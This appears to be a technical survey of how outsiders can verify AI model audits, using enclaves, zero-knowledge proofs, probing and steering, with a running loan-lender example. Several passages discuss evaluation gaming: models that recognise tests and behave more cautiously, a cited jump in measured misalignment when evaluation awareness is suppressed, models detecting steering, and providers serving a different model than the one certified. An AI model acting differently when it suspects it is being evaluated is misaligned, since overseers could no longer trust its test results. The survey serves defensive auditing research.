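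| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, from 2.04 tokens per second to 1.84 on four cores. It roughly doubled the price because Amazon's design requires a larger machine, part of which the enclave cannot use. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, which was about 100 times faster. Writing a 200-token letter for each of the lender's 10,000 applications would take almost two weeks in the enclave and under three hours on the GPU.

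Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference. That ratio corresponds to the price of the four-core CPU machine without an enclave. The enclave's price of $5.80 gives a ratio of about 48.

They attribute the gap in MMLU accuracy to the lower precision and a smaller context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Formatting also contributed. The model was instructed to answer with a single letter, and any reply the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. Excluding those replies raises the enclave's accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. A relying party that saw only the signed score could not tell how many of the errors were wrong answers and how many were unreadable replies.

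The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% in the three CPU columns, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between these set-ups to random sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once. An enclave signs the result of a single run, which includes this random variation. An audit with a pass mark near a model's true score therefore needs more than 500 questions, or a rule for averaging several runs.

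The overhead estimates have quickly become outdated. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's H100 can already work as part of an enclave, and Allen and colleagues report that encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with eight billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Several companies, including NEAR AI and Tinfoil, sell access to models that run this way.

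### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial with two real organisations on opposite sides took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that organisations will not share, ran it with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It was a rehearsal that used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions.

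Each side first provided a mock version of its asset, with the right format and invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real thing. Both sides then reviewed and signed the program, and an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The machines needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

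Bucknall and colleagues point out that the trial covered only benchmarking and that the evaluator could still see the model's architecture. The trial also used public assets, so no secrets were at risk.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

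In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it a double-blind evaluation, meaning that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the provider cannot see the questions. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a small commercial one and ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

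Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent organisation, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

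Trask and colleagues give no scores from either evaluation, so the public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe the model is. The enclave also did not grade the AILuminate answers; AVERI decrypted them and its staff judged them. People may well be better than a scoring program at recognising hate speech, but when they do the grading, the hardware's signature can cover only the outputs, and an outsider has to trust AVERI for the scores. The pilot did show that a large company will load a commercial model's weights into an enclave alongside questions the company is not allowed to read, which the 2024 trial could not show.

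Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does, as the earlier timings also suggested. They would like an equivalent of a web browser's padlock icon, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates.

### Software that neither side may read in full

A measurement is a string of characters that shows the enclave is running some fixed software, but not what that software does. Reproducible builds link the measurement to source code that people can read. The developers publish the source and set up the build so that anyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The consumer organisation can read the source, build it, hash the result and compare the hash with the measurement. It can also leave this work to someone it trusts, since every honest builder gets the same hash, and one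 builder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Users still have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers, because nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the code inside their processors. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the same manufacturer already vouches for the signatures. Every customer also gets the same version of this code, so a cloud company cannot target one customer with a special version.

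Reading the source code is harder when the code is secret. Anyone who reads the program that runs the lender's model learns the model's architecture, and the consumer organisation may not want to show how it scores answers. But neither side can safely approve a program without checking it, because a line in it might send that side's own secret to the other. Trask and colleagues start from the observation that even a very secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret. A language model is a long series of calls to functions from public software libraries, such as "add these two tables of numbers".

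The lender can therefore black out parts of its program. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, and that none of those functions can send data over a network. The consumer organisation sees the rest of the program and an attestation that the hidden parts passed the check. It does not learn what the hidden parts compute, but it knows that they cannot send its questions over a network. The same method works for the evaluator's scoring code.

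The approved list controls only where data can go. Hidden arithmetic could still include a step that recognises typical test questions and makes the answers more cautious. The hash would cover this step along with the rest of the program, so the lender could not remove it later without changing the hash, but the evaluator could not detect the step.

#### What the Gemini pilot left out

Google's program for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions that are not in any public library. Rewriting the program without them would have taken too much engineering for the project, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check it all against an approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

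The operating system also fell short of the ideal. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These concessions matter more because, in the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. The general argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break the secrecy, and that they have little reason to. That is reassuring when neither has a stake in the audit, but Google had one as the model's owner. Intel and Nvidia supplied the chips, so Google did not control everything, but an evaluator who suspected Google of wanting the questions would have relied on Google for part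 of the evidence that it had not taken them.

The Cambridge prototype has a similar weakness. Amazon both makes the enclave hardware and rents it out, so it would not need another company's help to compromise the test. Allen and colleagues describe commercial enclave services as "essentially collaboration products" between hardware vendors and cloud operators. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestations, and neither company was a party to the test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add that anyone could run such a verification service. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a provider's result if it rented the machine from a company with no stake in the result and let the auditor choose the verifier.

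### Enclaves compared with zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof. The relying party has to trust the chip's design, the manufacturer's protection of its keys, and every layer of software up to the test program. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem if the machine is in the provider's own building.

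Schnabl and colleagues reply that the parties can repeat the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can use a signature it trusts. This makes the weights and questions harder to keep secret, because they then sit in several kinds of enclave and breaking any one of them can leak both. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three types, independently of the others. The chance of breaking all three, and so of forging three matching results, is about 1 in 8,000. The chance of breaking at least one, and so of causing a leak, is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. A provider whose weights cost tens of millions of dollars may prefer to use one type and ask people to trust it.

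#### Who sees the test

The main reason to accept these extra assumptions is that the enclave can keep the test questions from the provider. The enclave also addresses providers' worries about what an evaluator might do with access to their model, since they can approve the test program beforehand and the weights never leave the hardware.

Keeping the questions hidden also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. Bucknall and colleagues take this objection seriously and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators instead. They also discuss the view that providers should see the test because they can help to improve it. After the evaluator now called METR had audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that providers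 could give evaluators more information about the model, and that some wasted effort is worth accepting for the sake of independence. This seems right for the applications in the loan example, because the lender's engineers can explain how their model processes an application without knowing which 10,000 the consumer organisation has written.

#### Speed and model size

An enclave runs the test at nearly normal speed. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% overhead but did not measure it in their own pilot. Proving an answer with the systems of late 2026 still takes tens of times as much computing as producing it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore treats enclave-signed records of a model's accuracy, fairness or safety as the less compute-intensive alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

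An enclave with a GPU can also run the same floating-point model that customers use, so nobody has to certify an integer version and then argue that it behaves like the original. Free-text answers are much easier to handle too, because a judge model that grades refusal letters, or a tool that runs the code a model has written, is just another program to load and approve, provided it fits in the enclave.

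Large models are difficult to run in enclaves. The H100 in the Gemini pilot has 80 GB of memory, but a model with 400 billion weights needs about 400 GB even at 8 bits per weight. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for frontier models, whose weights can take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to spread a model over many chips with encrypted connections between them. The timing of messages between the chips may then reveal something about the model, a risk that the team behind the 2024 trial had already raised. Proof systems depend less on the memory of one chip. FlashProve has proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights on a single H100, though slowly.

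#### Checking the result later

Both methods leave a record that people can check long after the test. Checking an attestation means verifying a few signatures and comparing some hashes, which is far quicker than checking thousands of proofs. An outsider also needs the published source code and a reproducible build to learn what the hashes stand for.

A valid proof stays convincing as long as the underlying mathematics holds, no matter who had the machine, whereas an attestation depends on the security of the hardware that signed it. If a chip's signing key leaks in 2028, the thief can forge a favorable result and date it 2026. A public log protects against this backdating, because a result logged in 2026 cannot have been forged in 2028. It does not help if somebody was already exploiting a flaw during the audit. Schnabl and colleagues include the enclave's software image in every attestation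 so that people can revoke attestations from any version later found to be vulnerable. The borrower's agent would then have to ignore the lender's certificate until the lender had repeated the audit on a repaired machine.

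## Audits of weights, internal activity and training data

To find out whether the lender trained its model on the 10,000 test applications, an auditor has to check the training data, because the number of refusals isn't enough to tell. The lender guards that data as closely as the weights, but a cryptographic audit can check it without revealing it. The secret part of a zero-knowledge proof can include a dataset, and the pass condition can be any exact computation on the secrets.

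### Proving the training itself

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built such a system, ZkAudit, in 2024. Its first part proves that the hidden weights came from training on a hidden dataset. The provider does the following:

1. It commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
2. It takes random bits from a public source, which fix the order in which training goes through the examples.
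3. It trains the model and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each step.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples. The training program then calculates how the error would change if each weight changed (the gradient) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The proof has to cover all of this, not just the model's processing of the examples. The random order in step 2 matters because a provider that chose its own order could use it to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs without anyone noticing.

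In the second part, an outsider proposes a function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$. The provider computes $F$ privately and publishes the answer with a proof. This proof recomputes the hash of the weights, so the provider cannot answer for a different model. The consumer organisation could ask how many of the lender's training examples match one of the organisation's test applications, with zero required to pass. The lender has to agree to the question, and would presumably refuse an $F$ that revealed its training data.

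#### Division that rounds to the nearest number

The proof system works with whole numbers, so ZkAudit multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds it. After multiplying two scaled values, it has to divide by the scale factor, and the result is rarely whole. An earlier system for proving single runs of image models rounded the result down.

Rounding down is particularly bad for training. The update rule is $w' = w + \eta\,\Delta w$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is typically around 0.01, so many updates are smaller than the smallest unit the system can represent. Suppose four updates to one weight are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 units, which should move it by 2 units in total. Rounding each update down leaves the weight unchanged, while rounding each to the nearest whole number moves it by $0+1+1+0=2$ units.

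The proof system has no division operation, so the prover supplies the quotient and the verifier checks it by multiplication. To show that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover must find a remainder $r$ with

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c .$$

If $a = 7$ and $c = 4$, the exact answer is 1.75. The left side is $14 + 4 = 18$. With $b = 2$, the right side is $16 + r$, so $r = 2$, which is in the allowed range. A prover who claimed $b = 1$ would need $r = 10$, but $r$ must be below 8. Ordinary division with a remainder, $7 = 4 \cdot 1 + 3$, gives 1.

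Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the two kinds of division on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. For the smallest of three networks, the right label was among the model's five best guesses 59.1% of the time with rounding down and 70.4% with rounding to nearest. Rounding to nearest improved the other two networks' results by about ten percentage points each. These networks had already finished training, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about training.

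The calculation of probabilities needed a similar fix. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 come from dividing 500 and 1,000 by their sum, 1,500. Whole-number division rounds the results to 0 and 1. ZkAudit multiplies by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. In a test without ZkAudit's improvements to this calculation, training failed completely.

Finer precision makes the proofs slower. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of $2^{12}$ and 328 seconds with $2^{15}$, though checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second in both cases. With $2^{15}$, the accuracy of three image classifiers was within 0.7 percentage points of what they reached with normal training.

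### What the example audits cost

The paper's headline costs are $10 for auditing a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Each covers answering one question about a model whose training the provider has already proved. Proving the training starts at $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy. That figure is an estimate, because the team ran the full training but did not generate all the proofs.

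The $10 audit checks for censorship. A user suspects that a platform is pushing an item down the rankings and wants to know where the platform's own model would place it. Scoring every item inside a proof would be expensive, so the platform scores a random sample of $n$ items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated position is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The team used 600 samples for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 14,979 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$, which limits the chance of a larger error to about 10% in both cases. On a small model trained on 900,188 film ratings, the actual errors were 1.1% and 0.1%, and the audits cost $0.42 and $10.59.

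In the $108 copyright audit, the provider computes a numerical summary of each training image and proves that none of these summaries resembles that of the copyright holder's image. The training set had 1,020 photographs of flowers, so the audit cost about ten cents per photograph. The team gives no rate of missed or false matches, although the audit depends on how well the summaries capture resemblance. The consumer organisation would have the same difficulty if the lender had trained on reworded copies of its applications. An audit of how a dataset represents demographic groups costs the same.

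The most expensive example is a counterfactual audit, which tests how recommendations would change if some input or training setting had been different. The provider trains the model twice, proves both training runs and compares the results. For the film recommender, this audit cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a financial audit of a large US company costs $13 million on average, but a company of that size would also have a far larger model.

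### A valid proof from bad data

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name two major limitations of ZkAudit: it reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against manipulated training data. If the lender adds thousands of invented records in which applicants from one district always default, the model learns to refuse people from that district. Every proof of training is still valid, because the lender did train on the data it committed to. Asking about default rates by district might expose the pattern but would not show which records were invented.

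Later work has the same gap. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider can "freely choose or forge the committed dataset". An auditor therefore needs outside evidence about where the data came from, such as signed records from the bank that made the original loans. For a recommender, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest adding proofs that the provider correctly read the data from its database and prepared it for the model.

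ZkAudit allows a provider to start with a public pre-trained model, and the team's image classifiers were fine-tuned from existing networks. Their copyright audit therefore covers the flower photographs used for fine-tuning but not the images used to train the original network. A lender that adapted a public language model could likewise prove which data it added, but the test applications might already be in the public model's training data.

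### Language models

Proving every training step is far too slow for a large language model. Kaizen, another 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove each step for a network of about 10 million weights, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT*. A thousand steps would take about ten days. Allen and colleagues add that training tolerates low-precision arithmetic less well than running a model does, and that existing methods fall far short of what the best models would require.

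A provider could prove only the fine-tuning. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a data policy, so that the proof fails if the provider uses a forbidden example, skips an update or exceeds a quota. Such a proof could be quite informative about the lender, whose past loan decisions are probably used in fine-tuning.

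#### Proving the outcome of training

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, does not prove any training steps. The provider commits to a finished checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), the auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model predicts it. The default measure is the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i),$$

which is small when the model with weights $\theta$ gives high probability to each next token. If the lender claims to have trained its model on lending law, the auditor can choose unpublished legal texts and require a loss within an agreed range. Published results that the paper cites suggest that the differences are large enough to measure: in one, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99.

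The same proof can compare a checkpoint with an earlier one, or the losses on texts about two groups of people. It can also check for memorisation, because an unusually low loss on a test application suggests that the model saw it in training, although a form full of standard phrases would be easy to predict anyway.

This is evidence about what the model can do, and only indirectly about how it got there. A lender that had bought the weights from someone else would pass just as easily. The estimated proof times are short, at 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, on a text of 512 tokens. But the team got these figures by timing individual operations on synthetic numbers and adding them up, not by timing complete proofs for real models.

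#### Checking a sample of the training steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records the whole training run but replays only some steps. After each update, the software multiplies the weights by fixed random directions and hashes the result as a fingerprint. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights, which makes it easier to catch when the software replays the step. The record also includes hashes of the training data, so a verifier can check it for a particular example.

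Training took at most 1.19 times as long on models of up to two billion weights, but the assurance is weaker. If the software replayed 1% of steps, a trainer that falsified 500 of them would escape every replay with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, but one that falsified a single step would escape 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma's practical version also relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify the program. In both settings they consider, the verifier has the final model, so the method does not yet suit a lender that keeps its weights secret.

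Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training of the largest models without revealing even the architecture. The trainer would commit to its data, starting weights and a full description of the training procedure, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables would independently hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a training run. An auditor would later pick a step, and the trainer would repeat it and prove that randomly chosen values are correct. Because the proofs follow the chips' floating-point arithmetic, the trainer doesn't need to train an integer version of the model.

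The auditor would check 4,605 values in each of the main tables of numbers. If 1% of the values in a table are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. If only one value in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is about 63%. That is acceptable for the proposal's main purpose, checking how much computing power a developer has used, but a small, deliberate change could go undetected, as with Song's sampling.

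Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost 2% to 10% more under their proposal, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. They say a negative result would force a redesign. The proposal does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning after the main training, although they describe both as increasingly important to frontier capability.

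### Reading the internals of a hidden model

For all these proofs, somebody must specify in advance what to check. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may need to explore the model directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access to the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. It reports that outsiders' access to internals is currently highly limited. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued for deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also notes a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

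Suppose the consumer organisation suspects that the lender's model recognises test applications and treats them more generously. It could write some applications that look like tests and others that look real, run both through the model, and record the activations $h$ in one layer. It could then train a probe, a small classifier that calculates $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "test" if the result is positive. If the probe works on new applications, the activations contain information about whether an application looks like a test, but the model may not use that information.

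Steering can show whether the model's pass depended on recognising the test. The auditor subtracts the average activation for the realistic applications from the average for the test-like ones to get $v$. As the model runs, the auditor replaces each activation $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and counts the refusals again. If they rise from 40 to 800, the original pass probably depended on that recognition.

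Gradients can help an auditor find which parts of an application affect the model's decision. The auditor calculates how much the model's tendency to refuse would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. A large value for the applicant's postcode would be a reason to try the same application with other postcodes.

#### Keeping the weights from leaking

All of this can run inside an enclave, so that the auditor never holds the weights. But the activations are sensitive too, because they can reveal the weights. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix, $y = Wx$. If the input has $n$ entries, an auditor who could take away the layer's inputs and outputs for $n$ linearly independent examples could arrange them as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, so that $Y = WX$, and recover the weights as $W = YX^{-1}$. For $n = 6{,}000$, thirty applications of 200 tokens each could be enough,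 since every token provides one example.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore combines the enclave with controls on what leaves the machine and a standard interface that gives auditors useful signals without the raw weights. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested a similar design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran in an enclave spread over eight Nvidia H200 chips, whereas the Gemini pilot used a single chip. The think tank used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading and changing activations.

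The reported overhead of 33% to 38% compares the same tool with the enclave's protection on and off, so it leaves out the slowdown caused by the tool itself. Normally the serving program records the hundreds of instructions needed for a token and replays them with one command. The tool cannot read activations during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the processor has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted connection. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, which seem to come from a smaller model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds and a run with both the tool and the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long.

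The test is good evidence that the software runs on a large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service. They report no findings about GLM-5.1's safety and no participation by its developer. *vLLM-Lens* works only with the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Pour Demain's design would need further tools because it includes gradients and an analysis of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token.

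An enclave could sign the result of a white-box test just as it signs a score. The test might require at most 100 refusals both with and without the steering, and the attestation could include a hash of $v$ so that nobody can replace $v$ with a harmless direction. A zero-knowledge proof could cover the same calculation, but the auditor would first need access to the activations to find $v$.

### How far to trust the readings

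According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, is particularly worried about models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to address this, and says that evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used steering.

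*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a misalignment score of 0% in a test of its behaviour, but that the score rose to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising evaluations. Someone who saw only the outputs would have had no reason to doubt the 0% score. The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, however, because subtracting a direction can disturb other things the model does. To check for this, an auditor should also subtract random directions of the same size and see whether the score rises as much.

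Methods for reading activations have improved, but they don't always beat questioning the model. *Activation Oracles* trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In three tests where a model keeps a secret, this method beat every other white-box method, but on one of the tests at least one black-box method did as well or better. The researchers could check the answers because they knew the secrets, whereas there are no known answers to check against for the lender's model.

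Steering results are also hard to compare. *SteeringControl* (2025) found that studies of the same behaviour, such as refusal, use different data, different ways of finding a direction and different definitions of the behaviour. Two competent auditors could therefore choose different directions for "this is a test" and get different refusal counts from the lender's model. An auditor that tries several directions should report all the results, because the lender would prefer the result with the fewest refusals.

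The model may also notice the steering. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* describes strong evidence that models can do this, and warns that a model could infer from the steering that it is being evaluated, so steering meant to hide a test could reveal it. How often models notice depends on the model and the steering direction. The author has built a prototype that searches for a steering strength that changes behaviour without the model detecting it, but some combinations of model and direction may have no such strength.

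## Whether the tested model is the one that answers

A certificate applies to one committed set of weights, but a lender can obtain it with one model and answer customers with another. South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario" in which a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety and fairness, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports the good results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning. The certificate is genuine, but it is worthless to a borrower unless something shows that the lender's answers come from the tested weights.

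### Evidence that arrives with the answer

The lender can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. The borrower's agent sends an application $x^*$ and gets back a decision $y^*$, with a proof that the model in the lender's commitment produces $y^*$ from $x^*$. The agent verifies the proof and checks that the commitment matches the one in the certificate.

With FlashProve, according to Pogorelec, a client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment and then one proof per request. A loan application of 1,024 tokens would need about nine seconds of proving on one chip. That is little computation for a loan decision, but a lot for each answer from a chatbot that handles millions of questions a day. Each commitment also covers only about 16 million requests, which would last a lender with 10,000 applications a day more than four years but might last a popular chatbot only a day. The provider would then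 have to make a new commitment and presumably prove that it contains the same weights as the old one, because otherwise nobody could match it with the certificate.

Serving the model from an enclave, with a signed record linking each answer to the audit result, takes less computation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving at the time had passed its audit.

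The enclave also lets the borrower's agent check an attestation before it sends anything, whereas a proof about an answer cannot exist until the lender has received the application. That is too late for a borrower who is still deciding whether to hand over financial records. Sending an invented application first would not help much, because the lender could use the tested model for that one and another model for the real one.

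Even the right model can be given an altered input. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs enclave records for public agencies that use language models to assess grant proposals. One threat Bicakci considers is that somebody hides passages that would lower a proposal's score before the model reads it. The signed record therefore contains a hash of the original submission and another of the cleaned-up text that the model read, along with the time, the output, and measurements of the model and the marking scheme. In a loan application, a dishonest lender could hide something favourable, such as the borrower's second income. If the clean-up procedure is public, the borrower's agent can apply it to its own copy of the application and compare the resulting hash with the one in the record.

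### Proofs on demand

South and colleagues also propose a less demanding strategy, "predict, then prove". The provider answers at once, saves the data needed for a proof, and generates the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterwards. They think this would suit settings where a model has to remain auditable over time, such as medicine.

A late proof shows only that the provider has a model with the committed weights that can produce $y^*$ from $x^*$, not that this model produced the answer at the time. This hardly matters if the provider eventually proves every answer, since every borrower got a decision that the tested model would also give. Song adds that running the tested model afterwards takes at least as much computation as running it in the first place, so the provider saves nothing. The remaining risk is that a borrower acts on a false answer before the proof is due.

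To save more, the provider can prove only the answers that somebody challenges. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers comes from another model and an auditor challenges $k$ answers at random. Each challenge misses the substitution with probability $1-f$, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $k = 300$, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. For $f = 10\%$, 29 challenges give the same confidence, and for $f = 0.1\%$ it takes about 3,000. The number of challenges needed hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 300 work about as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove 300 loan decisions in about 47 minutes.

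If all 300 proofs succeed, the auditor can be fairly confident that $f$ is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Even this conclusion depends on several assumptions.

The lender must not know in advance which answers the auditor will challenge. If challenges always come on Mondays, or from an account the lender recognises, the lender can use the tested model for those answers and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor should therefore choose which answers to challenge after the lender has given them, using random numbers the lender cannot predict or influence.

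The draw also requires a complete list of answers. A lender that keeps the only log can delete or replace the false answers before the draw. To prevent this, the lender should publish a hash of each day's log before the draw, in a form that lets every customer check that the log includes their application and answer. A customer who challenges their own answer does not need the log, but does need the lender's signature on the answer, because otherwise the lender could deny having sent it. As with the test itself, a missing proof should count as a failure.

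A late proof succeeds whenever the two models agree, which they often will if the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse". Suppose a cheap model handles 1% of the applications and disagrees with the tested model on one in twenty of those. Only 0.05% of all answers would fail a challenge. The chance of finding one with 300 challenges is about 14%, and a 95% chance would take nearly 6,000.

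An average can also hide a pattern. The lender might use the cheap model for every applicant from one small district and nobody else. Overall $f$ could then be 1%, but it would be 100% in that district. A borrower there learns more from challenging their own answer than from a random sample.

Honest providers can also fail challenges if rounding changes an answer. If an honest provider failed one challenge in a thousand, an audit of 300 challenges would raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Song aims for at most one failure in $2^{20}$ responses, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm in such an audit to about 0.03%.

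#### Who pays for challenges

Proving an answer costs far more than producing it, so South and colleagues suggest that customers pay for their own challenges and receive a reward if the provider fails one. They propose a reward of $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost and $p$ is the probability. This covers the customer's costs on average if $p$ is the chance that a challenge exposes a substitution. If a challenge costs ten cents and 1% of challenges succeed, the reward should be $10. But customers of an honest provider would pay and never receive a reward, so they have little reason to keep challenging. South and colleagues also say that the provider could pay where the law requires audits.

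Penalties can make rare challenges effective. Suppose each swapped answer saves the lender one cent and an auditor challenges 300 answers in every million, so each swapped answer has a 0.03% chance of being challenged. If a challenge always exposes the swap, a fine of about $34 per discovery is enough to make swapping unprofitable. A lender that swaps models to discriminate, rather than to save money, may be willing to pay the fine.

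*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling protocol designed partly for providers who fear such penalties. The provider commits to the intermediate values of a run and reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes. A single check may miss a substitution, but repeated queries raise the chance of detection. In experiments on an image classifier and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, several ways of faking the intermediate values failed. The security argument assumes that the substituted model behaves differently from the tested one, so a lightly fine-tuned copy might be too similar to catch.

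### Running the model again

An independent party can check an answer by running the tested model on the same input and comparing the results. Song notes that this requires the weights, the full text the model read, and the random seed used for sampling. A customer of a closed model has only the visible part of the text.

An enclave loaded with the certified weights could instead rerun a random sample of the logged answers, while the lender serves customers from its ordinary machines. One enclave could then check many ordinary machines. The arithmetic of challenges and the assumptions about the log would stay the same.

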